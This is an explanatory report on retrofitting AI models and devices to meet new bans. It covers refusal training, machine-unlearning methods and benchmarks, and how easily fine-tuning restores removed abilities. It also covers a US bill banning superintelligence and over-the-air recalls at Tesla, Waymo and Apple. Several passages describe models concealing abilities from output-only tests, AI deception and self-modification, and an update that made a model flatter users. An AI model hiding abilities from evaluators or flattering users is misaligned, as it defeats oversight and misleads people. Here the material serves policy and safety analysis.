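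The finished model declines most requests like those in the examples, but it keeps the ability. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that such training mostly changes the first few words of a reply. In 2023, Qi and other colleagues showed that customers who fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose can weaken its refusals without meaning to. A provider that sells fine-tuning therefore has to test its customers' versions as well as its own.

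The main drawback of refusal training is that models also refuse some lawful requests. Röttger and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program, and Meta's Llama 2 flatly refused 38% of them. Developers have since improved on this. For GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI rewarded the model for giving as much help as it safely could, whereas earlier training taught models either to comply or to refuse.

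A company can include refusal training in an ordinary update, so for most bans on outputs it is the only change to the weights the company can finish by the deadline.

### The unlearning objective

Ideally, unlearning would produce a model that behaves exactly like one that had never seen the data. Engineers start with the trained model, a set *F* of examples to forget and a set *K* of examples to keep, usually ordinary text that stands in for everything else the model can do. The basic method looks for the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

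*J*(θ) = *L*(θ, *K*) − λ × *L*(θ, *F*)

- θ (theta) stands for all the model's weights, which are the only thing that training changes.
- *L*(θ, *K*) is the model's average loss on the examples to keep.
- *L*(θ, *F*) is its average loss on the examples to forget.
- λ (lambda) is a positive number that the engineers choose. A larger λ puts more emphasis on forgetting.
- *J*(θ) is the total that training tries to minimise.

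*J* subtracts λ times the loss on *F*, so training can lower *J* by making the model worse on *F*. Suppose λ is 0.1, the loss on *K* is 2.00 and the loss on *F* is 0.10, which makes *J* 1.99. If training raises the loss on *F* to 4.60 and the loss on *K* to 2.05, *J* falls to 1.59. The new model is better as measured by *J*, although it is slightly worse at everything else. A loss of 2.00 means the model is as uncertain about each next word as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely words, compared with 7.8 at a loss of 2.05.

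The basic method also has no built-in stopping point. Each time the probability of the forbidden text falls tenfold, the loss on *F* rises by another 2.3, so lowering the probability further always improves the training objective, and this can eventually reduce the model to nonsense. A later method, negative preference optimisation, replaces the second term with a penalty that levels off. In its simplest form, the penalty is 2 × ln(1 + *r*), where *r* is the forbidden text's probability divided by its probability in the original model. The penalty falls from 1.39 to 0.19 as *r* drops from 1 to a tenth, but only by another 0.17 as *r* drops to a hundredth.

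Some methods train the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the subject being removed, which is much like refusal training. Others scramble the model's internal signals whenever it processes text on that subject.

The computing is quick, probably taking hours or days even for a large model. Preparing *F* takes more effort. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) surveys earlier methods and finds that they all need someone to identify the unwanted knowledge first and write it down as examples. A company can do this for a novel or a person's address, but the EU's nudification ban depends on consent, which can't be seen in a picture, so no set *F* can separate the banned images from the lawful ones. Engineers could at most try to remove the model's ability to generate realistic nudity altogether.

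Attempts to remove an ability from a trained model have not fully worked. Researchers have developed ways to erase a concept such as nudity from image generators. Pham and colleagues (2023) tested seven of these methods in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods*, and none had completely removed the concepts it was meant to erase.

### What the tests find

TOFU, an influential 2024 test by Maini and colleagues, uses 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The researchers trained a model on this material, had it unlearn some of the authors and compared it with a model that had never been trained on those authors. They had to invent the authors because it would be expensive to build a version of a commercial model that had never been trained on text about a real person.

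For the second, WMDP, Li and colleagues wrote 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Their own unlearning method, which scrambles internal signals, gave these results on a small open-weight model called Zephyr-7B:

| Test | Before unlearning | After | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons questions | 64% | 31% | 25% |
| Cyberattack questions | 44% | 28% | 25% |
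| General knowledge | 58% | 57% | 25% |

By these figures, the model lost more than four-fifths of its advantage over guessing in biology and only one point in general knowledge. Its performance fell by more than that in related subjects such as virology and computer security, but those drops barely show in a general average.

Most of the knowledge removed by unlearning can come back after a little further training. Deeb and Roger (2024) found that such training restored 88% of the accuracy models had before unlearning, so a model that originally scored 64% would return to about 56%. Che and colleagues (2025) found that 16 steps of further training could undo the effects of leading unlearning methods. Later updates for unrelated purposes can also bring back some of the knowledge, so a provider would have to repeat the test after every release.

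Newer methods make forgotten material harder to recover, but they still fall short of retraining. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tests one such method, DareU, on TOFU, scoring from 0 to 1 how closely the model's answers match the wording of the right ones. In one experiment, the model treated with DareU scored 0.41 on the authors to forget and 0.80 on those to keep. The target for the authors to forget is above zero because a model that has never read about an author still guesses some of the words. After further training, models treated with the usual methods rapidly recovered what they had forgotten. The DareU model resisted this better, and a model retrained without the data resisted it best.

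Researchers still use TOFU but have begun to replace it because it makes unlearning look easier than it is. The model learns TOFU's facts in a short extra round of training, while the facts a regulator cares about usually come from the original training on billions of pages. Deeb and Roger warned that tests using facts added after the original training can overstate how durable unlearning is.

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, propose SUITE, a test of knowledge removal that asks about real facts in many ways. They argue that earlier tests missed knowledge that resurfaces when a question is rephrased, and checked too little of what should remain, which is much harder to sample because it includes every fact outside the target. Their method achieved the best balance between forgetting the target facts and keeping the rest on three language models.

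*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GEMMU, a test for models that handle pictures as well as text. It is also built on real knowledge, and it includes examples that the engineers did not use for unlearning. Without them, a tester cannot tell whether a model has forgotten a person or only the photographs of that person in *F*. When the researchers tested existing methods with GEMMU, many of the gains did not carry over to new examples, and some conclusions from earlier tests no longer held.

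The best method is hard to identify because, as *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) points out, researchers have tested their methods on different models and with different measures. The same paper finds that a model can pass the standard tests and still reveal the supposedly forgotten facts when a user rewords the request. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes that most methods trade off practicality, completeness and robustness.

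### Why hiding an ability can look like removing it

A regulator usually tests a model by sending it requests and reading the replies. A model that has lost an ability and a model that has only been trained not to use it both give a wrong answer or none. Even a very long list of questions covers a tiny part of what users might ask, and the two models may differ only on questions outside that list.

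Test scores sometimes reveal a hidden ability. On 100 questions with four options each, a model without the ability should get about 25 right, give or take four or five. A score of 10 would be very unlikely by chance, so the model is probably recognising the right answers and avoiding them. But a model that has learned to choose at random would pass this check.

More reliable tests require the model's weights or the provider's help, so a regulator with only an ordinary user account cannot run them. A tester can train the model a little further and see how quickly the ability returns. If it returns much faster than a model without the ability could learn it, the ability was still there. However, there may be no such model to compare with.

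Even a good test of the weights does not cover the whole product. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that also use search, stored memory and other tools. The review concludes that tests of the model alone cannot show that the unwanted knowledge is gone from these other parts, or that it will stay gone after the next update. For example, an assistant that has unlearned a person's address may find it again in its saved notes or on the web.

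The difference between hiding an ability and removing it matters most when people outside the provider can get the weights. Users of a model that runs on the provider's own computers can only send it requests, so hiding an ability well may be as effective as removing it. The EU accepts this approach for nudification if the safeguards are adequate. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so a provider that publishes weights after unlearning should assume that other people can bring the ability back.

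### Training a new model without the data

Retraining from scratch gives the strongest assurance that an ability is gone, because a model cannot recover what it never learned. Engineers filter the banned material out of the training data, train a new base model on the rest with the ordinary objective, and repeat all the original fine-tuning and testing. A company ordered to delete its model, as Everalbum was, has no cheaper way to replace it.

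The best evidence that filtering training data works comes from small language models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted relearning the subject through up to 10,000 steps of further training on it, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use such information when it appeared in the request, so a product with web search would need other protection.

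Results are worse when the banned material overlaps with ordinary material. In November 2022 Stability AI released version 2.0 of its image generator Stable Diffusion, after filtering adult content out of the training pictures. The filter was so strict that it also discarded many harmless pictures of people, and users complained that the model drew human bodies badly. Stability AI loosened the filter and released version 2.1 within two weeks. Many users stayed with version 1.5, whose weights they had already downloaded.

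Retraining one of the largest models would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates from the research group Epoch AI up to July 2026, which put the most expensive training run at that level, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. By a rough calculation, a run using 100,000 processors for 100 days at $2 an hour each would cost a similar amount, $480 million. Epoch AI expected the largest runs to pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

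The original developer would not have to pay for everything twice. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that about $500 million of this went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments and other work whose results the company still has. Staff, another large part of the original cost, would also have less to do. Retraining would still use processors that the company could otherwise use for its next model, which may be the larger loss.

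Time is a bigger obstacle than money for a company with a deadline. A 100-day training run followed by 73 days of fine-tuning and testing takes 173 days, even if the filtered data are ready on the first day. The EU gave companies 131 days to comply after it officially published its nudification ban, so a company that started on the day of publication would have finished six weeks late. Training runs have also been getting longer, which Epoch AI says accounts for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018.

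Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found a cheaper method that might suit some cases. They first unlearned an ability, then trained a partly reset copy of the model to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The copy learns the behaviour without the hidden remains of the ability. On simple language and arithmetic tasks, it resisted recovery of the ability as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing. At that rate, the $480 million run would still cost about $290 million or more. Developers can also prepare for removal by keeping risky data or abilities separate during the first training run, but that does not help with an existing model.

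### A ban on a general ability

All of these methods depend on engineers being able to separate the banned ability from the model's other abilities. A bill before the US Congress would ban some abilities that they probably cannot separate. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it later that month. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, the bill is meant to stop companies from building machines that people cannot control.

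Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to write safety rules. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and includes any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such capabilities. Under that wording, an ability that was hidden rather than removed, and that returns after a little further training, would still count.

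The bill also bans systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that could lead to superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and a company could not use one internally either. Reason, a libertarian magazine, describes two of the traits, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes three more. The assessments in this table are estimates:

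| Trait | What it depends on | Chance of removing it from an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Mostly specialist knowledge | Fair with retraining, poor with unlearning alone |
| Getting past restrictions to hack into computers | Programming, and finding faults in code | Poor, because the same skill helps owners fix the faults |
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Programming, mathematics and planning | Almost none without ruining the model for technical work |
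| Deceiving humans | Language, and predicting what people will believe | Training can make it rarer but leaves the capacity |
| Modifying its own functions | Access to its own code, instructions or weights | Good, because the company can withdraw the access |

Unlearning is difficult to apply to AI research because an AI researcher's work is largely ordinary programming and mathematics, so the examples to forget would be nearly the same as the examples to keep. If the two sets were identical, the unlearning objective would reduce to (1 − λ) × *L*. Training would then improve the ability it was meant to remove if λ were below 1, and would destroy that ability and everything else that depends on it if λ were above 1.

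Weapons knowledge is the best candidate for removal because *F* and *K* overlap least there, but a model that understands chemistry well may work out some of what the filter removed. Self-modification is easier to stop than the other abilities because it depends on permissions outside the model. Within days, a company could take away an assistant's ability to rewrite its own instructions, though a strict reading of the bill might still cover a model that could do this if someone gave it access.

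Reason uses the sponsors' own words to argue that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. When they introduced the bill, Sanders and Casar said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", which match two of the listed traits. Reason also cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The magazine concedes that whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but sees no such doubt about "automate".

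The sponsors' press release does not settle the matter, because a court would apply the bill's text. For the strongest models, though, Reason's reading is hard to avoid. The clause on deception could cover many more models, since almost any chatbot can write a false statement that somebody believes. Its scope would depend on how regulators and courts defined deceiving.

Casar told reporters in September that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of medical breakthroughs that the technology might bring. This is a fair answer to the claim that all AI development would stop, but it concerns the pause, not traits that existing products already have. The supporters' better reply is that the bill is meant to restrain the most powerful systems now. Sanders argued that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced.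 *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who support the bill in a personal capacity or in signed statements.

On this view, losing current products is justified, and whether engineers can remove a trait matters less than whether the system is dangerous. Others who worry about the same risks think the bill goes too far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary but opposes a permanent ban imposed by one country alone (Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the problem seriously but asked for a more measured approach.

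Failing to remove a banned ability could bring severe penalties, including up to 20 years in prison in some cases. According to Reason, the criminal provisions cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, adds that individual employees could face ten-year bans from the industry. If a company's engineers knew how often unlearned abilities return and relied on unlearning anyway, a prosecutor might well call that reckless.

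The bill is unlikely to pass soon in its present form. It lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, but a new version would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" against AI that improves itself, which he thinks some Republicans might support. For companies with products in use, the shorter bill could be nearly as hard to obey as the longer one, because it would target the ability to do AI research, which engineers are least able to separate from a model's other abilities.

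A company facing such a ban could go back to an older and weaker model, as OpenAI did for a few days in 2025 after an update made its model flatter users. Customers would lose a year or more of improvements, including many unrelated to AI research. The full bill would also make it illegal to possess the newer model, so the company could not keep it in storage. The sponsors' summary provides for supervised removal of dangerous capabilities, but this would help only if the supervisors could test whether an ability had been removed or only hidden.

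## Updating or disabling products already sold

Once a new version is trained, a provider that runs the model on its own computers can switch every user to it at once. The maker of a car or a watch has to update a device that somebody else owns, and the owner may be slow to install the change or later undo it. The best-documented cases involve cars, because American carmakers must report safety defects to a regulator that publishes much of the paperwork.

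### The duty to recall

In the United States, a carmaker that finds a safety defect has five working days to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car safety regulator. It must then notify the owners and fix the defect for free. This is legally a recall even if the car never goes back to a workshop. NHTSA can order a recall, but companies usually start one themselves once they know what the agency has concluded. If NHTSA doubts that a fix works, it can open an investigation called a *recall query* and can order a better fix.

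The EU's AI Act also defines "recall" broadly, to include disabling an AI system or taking it out of service as well as getting it back from customers. Providers of high-risk systems must correct, disable, withdraw or recall any that break the rules. When a national authority finds that a risky system breaks the act, it can give the company at most 15 working days to take corrective action. A company can change software on a server in that time, but few makers could update millions of devices in customers' hands.

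### How an update reaches a device

The maker tests the new software and signs it with a secret cryptographic key, so that the device can reject software from anyone else. It usually sends the update to a small share of devices first and looks for faults. Each device downloads the files, checks the signature and installs the new version while idle, often keeping the old one in case the new one fails to start. The device then reports its version number so the maker can count how many devices have the change.

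Tesla had to update 2,031,220 cars in its December 2023 Autopilot recall. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had fixed 1,821,966 of them, or 90%, by its first quarterly report, and 2,007,492, or 98.8%, by the end of 2025. Recalls that need a workshop visit fix a much smaller share of vehicles. The US Government Accountability Office found that carmakers had fixed an average of 65% of the vehicles they recalled between 2000 and 2008.

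The last few cars take a long time to update. Tesla updated only about 14,000 in all of 2025, and nearly 24,000 still lacked the update at the end of the year. Some of those have probably been wrecked, although Tesla reported no cars as scrapped, stolen or exported, which is hard to believe for two million cars over two years. The share of cars still on the road that have the update is therefore probably a little higher than 98.8%.

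### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver must watch the road the whole time. NHTSA began investigating in August 2021, after Teslas using Autosteer hit stationary emergency vehicles. The agency reviewed 956 crashes, according to its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). In 109 of them, it could determine how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver, and in 59 of those it would have been visible for at least five seconds. NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an outlier among carmakers because it combined a weak system for keeping drivers attentive with very loose limits on using Autopilot.

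Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis, but on 12 December 2023 it filed a recall covering every car with Autosteer and planned to start sending out the new software at about the same time. The investigation had taken 28 months, so the speed of the update had little effect on how long drivers waited for it.

In a letter to Tesla on 6 May 2024, NHTSA (2024) listed the five parts of the remedy:

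| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers did not notice that Autosteer had switched off | An optional setting that starts Autopilot with a single pull. If the driver then overrides the steering by accident, cruise control switches off too, and the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers could use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks as the car approaches traffic controls there |
| Drivers stopped paying attention right after switching it on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
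| Drivers stopped paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera |
| Warnings were small and low on the screen | Larger text, placed higher, in the Model 3 and Model Y only |

Tesla told NHTSA that it had designed the basic version of Autosteer for highways with controlled access. None of the five changes stopped drivers from using it elsewhere. Tesla instead tried to make drivers use it more carefully, so the recall's success depended on how they responded.

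### The inquiry into the remedy

NHTSA opened a recall query on 25 April 2024, 135 days after the filing. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the opening notice, lists crashes after the update and the agency's early tests among the reasons. By then the agency knew of 20 crashes in cars with the new software. In nine, the car hit something in front of it; in six, it lost its grip on the road; and in five, the driver seemed to have switched off Autosteer by accident.

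The 20 crashes show that the update did not end the problem, but not whether it reduced the number of crashes. NHTSA had put 216 crashes from roughly the year before September 2023 into the same three groups, or about 17 a month. The 20 crashes occurred over four and a half months, a much lower rate of about four a month. But the second count was preliminary, and some cars did not get the update until well into 2024. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven each week with and without the remedy, which would allow a proper comparison.

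The agency's test is better evidence of a weakness. Its engineers covered the cabin camera, which the car can use to see whether the driver is looking at the road, and found no difference in when the warnings began between cars with and without the update. A driver who tapes over the camera would therefore get no earlier warning than before the recall. The result does not apply when the camera is uncovered, and the update may well have helped in that case.

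Part of the remedy was also optional. On cars updated over the air, the single-pull setting was off until the owner turned it on in a menu. The owner could turn it off again at any time, and NHTSA's testers were able to change it while driving. The setting was meant for drivers who did not realise that Autosteer had stopped, and such drivers are unlikely to look for it.

NHTSA also found that Tesla had changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring after releasing it. A maker can loosen a software remedy with another update, while a workshop repair normally stays as the mechanic left it. Tesla had also released two other updates, one to address skidding on wet roads and one to address crashes in turn lanes. Because NHTSA had already raised both problems with Tesla, it wanted to know why Tesla hadn't included these updates in the recall.

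Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy". The optional setting and the camera result fit that criticism, but the one-week suspension does restrict drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings.

The inquiry appears to be open. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, a third-party list, showed it as open in April 2026, and NHTSA does not appear to have published a closing notice since. After more than two and a half years, NHTSA has neither accepted the remedy, which almost every affected car has been running, nor ordered a better one.

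### Who checks the result

NHTSA depends heavily on the maker's own data. Tesla's cars send the company crash data over the mobile network, but mostly only for crashes severe enough to fire an airbag or a similar device. Airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that American police record. NHTSA also found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's system had missed, which can happen when a car has no signal or the crash breaks its antenna.

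Outsiders have even less information about whether the remedy works. In April 2025 a 2024 Model Y left a highway in Missouri, and the crash killed its driver. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, matched the crash to a report in which Tesla told NHTSA that a driver-assistance system was on. Tesla had redacted its account of the crash and its answer on whether the car was in conditions the system was built for. A car of that model year probably had the remedy from the factory or soon afterwards, but the public report does not show whether any part of it worked.

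### Updates that satisfied the regulator

NHTSA has closed other Tesla inquiries after software changes. In 2022 it began investigating complaints that Teslas braked suddenly for no reason while using driver assistance. Complaints fell after later updates, and in July 2026 the agency ended the inquiry, which by then covered 695,000 cars. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that it did so because the problem had been shown to pose little hazard. Some owners may have stopped complaining, so the fall in complaints is not a precise measure of the improvement.

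Tesla could fix unexpected braking without changing drivers' habits, and it can check the logs for events such as a car braking for a shadow. The Autopilot recall, however, had to make drivers more attentive, which engineers can influence but not guarantee.

Quartz (2026) reports that NHTSA closed its investigation of failing power steering in Teslas in June 2026, citing a recall of about 376,000 cars that Tesla had carried out with a remote update. NHTSA also ended an inquiry into a feature that lets owners move a parked car with their phone. NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* reports that Tesla had sent out six updates to help the car detect blocked cameras. The agency closed that inquiry because the incidents were few and minor, so it did not have to decide whether the last update had fixed everything.

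### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, owns all its cars, so it didn't have to wait for other owners to install its recall update. But a fault can remain even after every car is updated, as happened in that recall.

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars had long included a function for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, an over-the-air update made for another purpose changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, some cars stopped for a school bus, wrongly concluded that they were blocking it, and illegally drove on while its lights were still flashing.

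Waymo identified the fault in October and decided on 30 October to send a fix outside its normal schedule. All 3,067 affected vehicles had the fix by 17 November. When the company filed the recall on 10 December, it had no updates left to install and no owners to notify. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Before the filing, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, NHTSA official Tanya Topka asked the company whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Such a limit would have stopped the violations at those hours while engineers checked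 the fix, but Waymo would have lost service during some of its busiest hours.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the software fix for school bus violations was adequate and what caused the incidents that came after it. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had found happened after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

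The update may have worked better than the finding suggests. The first known incident came 56 days before the rollout ended, and the query opened 354 days after it ended. Excluding the summer holidays, the period after the rollout was still about five times as long as the period before. Even if the fix had cut the rate of incidents by three-quarters, there would have been about 25% more of them afterwards than before. Waymo's fleet may also have driven more miles in the later period. NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents or the miles driven, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate. The later incidents may also have had other causes, since the fix addressed one error in the cars' reasoning.

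### Apple's blood-oxygen feature

A maker can also use an update to disable a feature and later restore it. Apple did both after a US patent dispute that did not involve AI. In October 2023 the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe patents, ruled against Apple in a case brought by Masimo, a medical device company. The import ban covered watches that could measure the wearer's blood oxygen.

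An appeals court suspended the ban for a few weeks. When the suspension ended in January 2024, Apple began selling its newest watches in the United States with the function switched off, though they still contained the sensor. Watches Apple had already sold kept the function, because the order stopped imports and did not cover them. Two people could therefore own the same model, one with the feature and one without, depending on when they bought it. This had the same effect as grandfathering, applied to individual watches.

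Apple restored the blood oxygen feature in August 2025 with a software update. The watch now takes the reading and sends it to the owner's iPhone, which calculates and displays the oxygen level. Masimo's patents concerned a device worn on the body that both took the reading and calculated the level, and the US customs agency had agreed that the redesign was outside the import ban. Masimo sued the agency the same month, and in November the trade commission decided to examine the redesign.

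Customers who bought a watch in those 19 months got the function through the update, without new hardware. The update could not have provided it if Apple had removed the sensor to comply. Moving a calculation from one device to another is fairly ordinary engineering, so the legal work probably took more of the 19 months than the programming did.

### Encrypted backup in the United Kingdom

Apple's Advanced Data Protection is an optional setting that encrypts a user's online backups, photos and notes so that only the user's own devices hold the keys. In early 2025, newspapers reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to such data. On 21 February, Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain, but it could not turn it off for existing users.

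Apple normally keeps keys to a user's backups on its servers and can open the backups if a court requires it. When someone turns on Advanced Data Protection, Apple deletes its copies of the keys. Turning the setting off requires one of the user's devices to send the keys back, and Apple cannot make a device do this. It therefore told existing users that they would have to turn the setting off themselves, within a period it would announce later, to keep their iCloud accounts.

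Apple still controls only the account, so it can force the change only by threatening to close it. That is a severe step against a customer who has done nothing wrong, and Apple's announcement set no deadline. Meanwhile, existing users kept a protection that other customers could no longer get.

The withdrawal did not affect messages, passwords or health data, which Apple protects with the same kind of encryption by default. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that the government had issued a new order limited to British users' data, after American officials objected to the first one.

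### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

Tesla and Apple keep some link to the cars and iPhones they sell, but the publisher of an open-weight model usually has no link to the copies people download. The model is a set of files that a program on the user's own computer reads without contacting the publisher to report the version, look for updates or check whether the publisher still approves the model. A 4-gigabyte image model takes about five minutes to download on an ordinary home connection, and the copy then works offline for as long as somebody keeps it.

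The publisher of an open-weight model can release a safer version, but users can keep the old one, as many did with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Anyone with the weights can also undo unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge or abilities from a model.

Some publishers have tried to use the licence to keep some control over copies they have already released. In the original Stable Diffusion licence of 2022, the publisher reserved the right to restrict misuse of the model "remotely or otherwise" and required users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version", but the files contained nothing that could enforce either clause. The Apache 2.0 licence, which many developers of open-weight models use, gives publishers even less control. It grants copyright permission irrevocably, so the publisher cannot withdraw it from users who keep to the terms.

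### What hosts and app stores can remove

Most people get models from a few large websites, such as Hugging Face, that can delete a file in seconds. In December 2023 a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion contained images of child abuse. He recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. In August 2024 the company Runway removed the official copy of version 1.5 from Hugging Face without publicly explaining why. Another account soon uploaded a copy, and programs that had relied on the original only needed the new address.

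Add-on files are a harder case because there are so many. A small extra file can adapt a general image model to one person's face, and a user can make one in about 15 minutes from as few as 20 photographs. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 such files available for making deepfakes, with almost 15 million downloads in total. About 96% of the files depicted women. Civitai, the site that hosted most of them, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. In July, 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned files to Hugging Face.

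The ban at Civitai still had some effect. Those 5,000 files are about a seventh of the Oxford count, although the two lists do not match exactly and people may have kept other files privately. Removal makes such tools harder to find for a teenager who has never used one, but it does not affect copies that people already have.

Phone apps are easier to control, because most of them send their requests to a server. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, reported that Apple's and Google's app stores both carried dozens of apps that could digitally undress people, and Apple removed 28 of them. An installed app stays on the phone, but it stops working if the developer or web host shuts down its server. Google can also disable an installed Android app that it judges harmful. An app with a built-in model can keep working until the owner deletes it.

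Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host must let people report illegal material, and it can become liable if it knows about such material and leaves it up. Hosts can easily judge whether an add-on file trained to imitate one woman in sexual pictures is illegal. A general image model is harder to judge because nearly all of its uses are lawful. Hosts therefore have good reason to remove the add-on and leave the general model up.

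### How the law treats the publisher

The EU's AI Act exempts free and open-source AI systems from many of its duties, but not from the bans. Someone who publishes a ready-to-run undressing program therefore breaks the law even if the program is free. It is less clear whether the bans cover someone who publishes only a model's weights. They apply to AI systems, and the act treats a model as one component of a system, which also needs other components, such as an interface. A publisher could argue that it released only a component and that whoever built the app is responsible. That argument is much weaker if the publisher also runs a demonstration website or supplies the program that loads the weights.

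After a ban takes effect, a developer that has published a model's weights can stop offering the files, post a warning and release a version with better safeguards. It cannot update or disable copies that people have already downloaded, so a law requiring this would in practice forbid publishing weights. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, originally required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. After open-source developers protested, legislators limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control. The governor vetoed the bill for other reasons.

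Liability for harm also depends on control. The EU's new product liability directive covers software in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if it could have prevented the defect with an update. A carmaker that can update its cars over the air will find it hard to deny that it could have done so. The directive exempts open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business, but a company that publishes model weights to promote its paid services may not qualify.

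Legislators can also act against the person who holds the copy, as the Sanders–Casar bill would for any system it bans. A British bill of February 2025 included a narrower offence of possessing an AI tool made to generate child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. Such a law gives the police grounds to act when they find the files, for example on a computer seized for another crime. It does not help them identify who has the files, and neither can a publisher that never asked its users to register.

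## Design choices that make later compliance cheap or expensive

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer change the copies people download, and it makes that choice long before anyone proposes a ban. Many other retrofit costs also result from the maker's original design decisions. Some designs that reduce these costs use ordinary engineering. Others change how a company trains its models, and researchers have tried most of those only on models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

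### Control over the running product

A company that runs its model on its own servers can give every user a changed version at once. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours, while nearly 24,000 Teslas still lacked the Autopilot update two years after the recall. But the company pays for the processors behind every request and loses customers who need to work offline or refuse to send their data elsewhere. Authorities may also expect more of it than of a developer that publishes its model's weights. A company can also run most of the product on the user's device and only the contested function on a server.

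Feature flags are most useful when they depend on the user's location, age group and sign-up date. The server looks up the matching setting in a table at each request, so a new rule in one state means changing one row. The age column needs three values (adult, minor and unknown), because New York's law treats a user of unknown age as a minor. The sign-up date lets a company keep a feature for existing users only, as Replika did with erotic role-play. If the look-up fails, the safe choice for a banned feature is to turn it off.

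Flags take little work to add but a good deal to maintain. Ten flags that can each be on or off allow 1,024 combinations, more than companies typically test. Reusing old flags is also dangerous. In 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital reused one, which restarted an abandoned program on a single server. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

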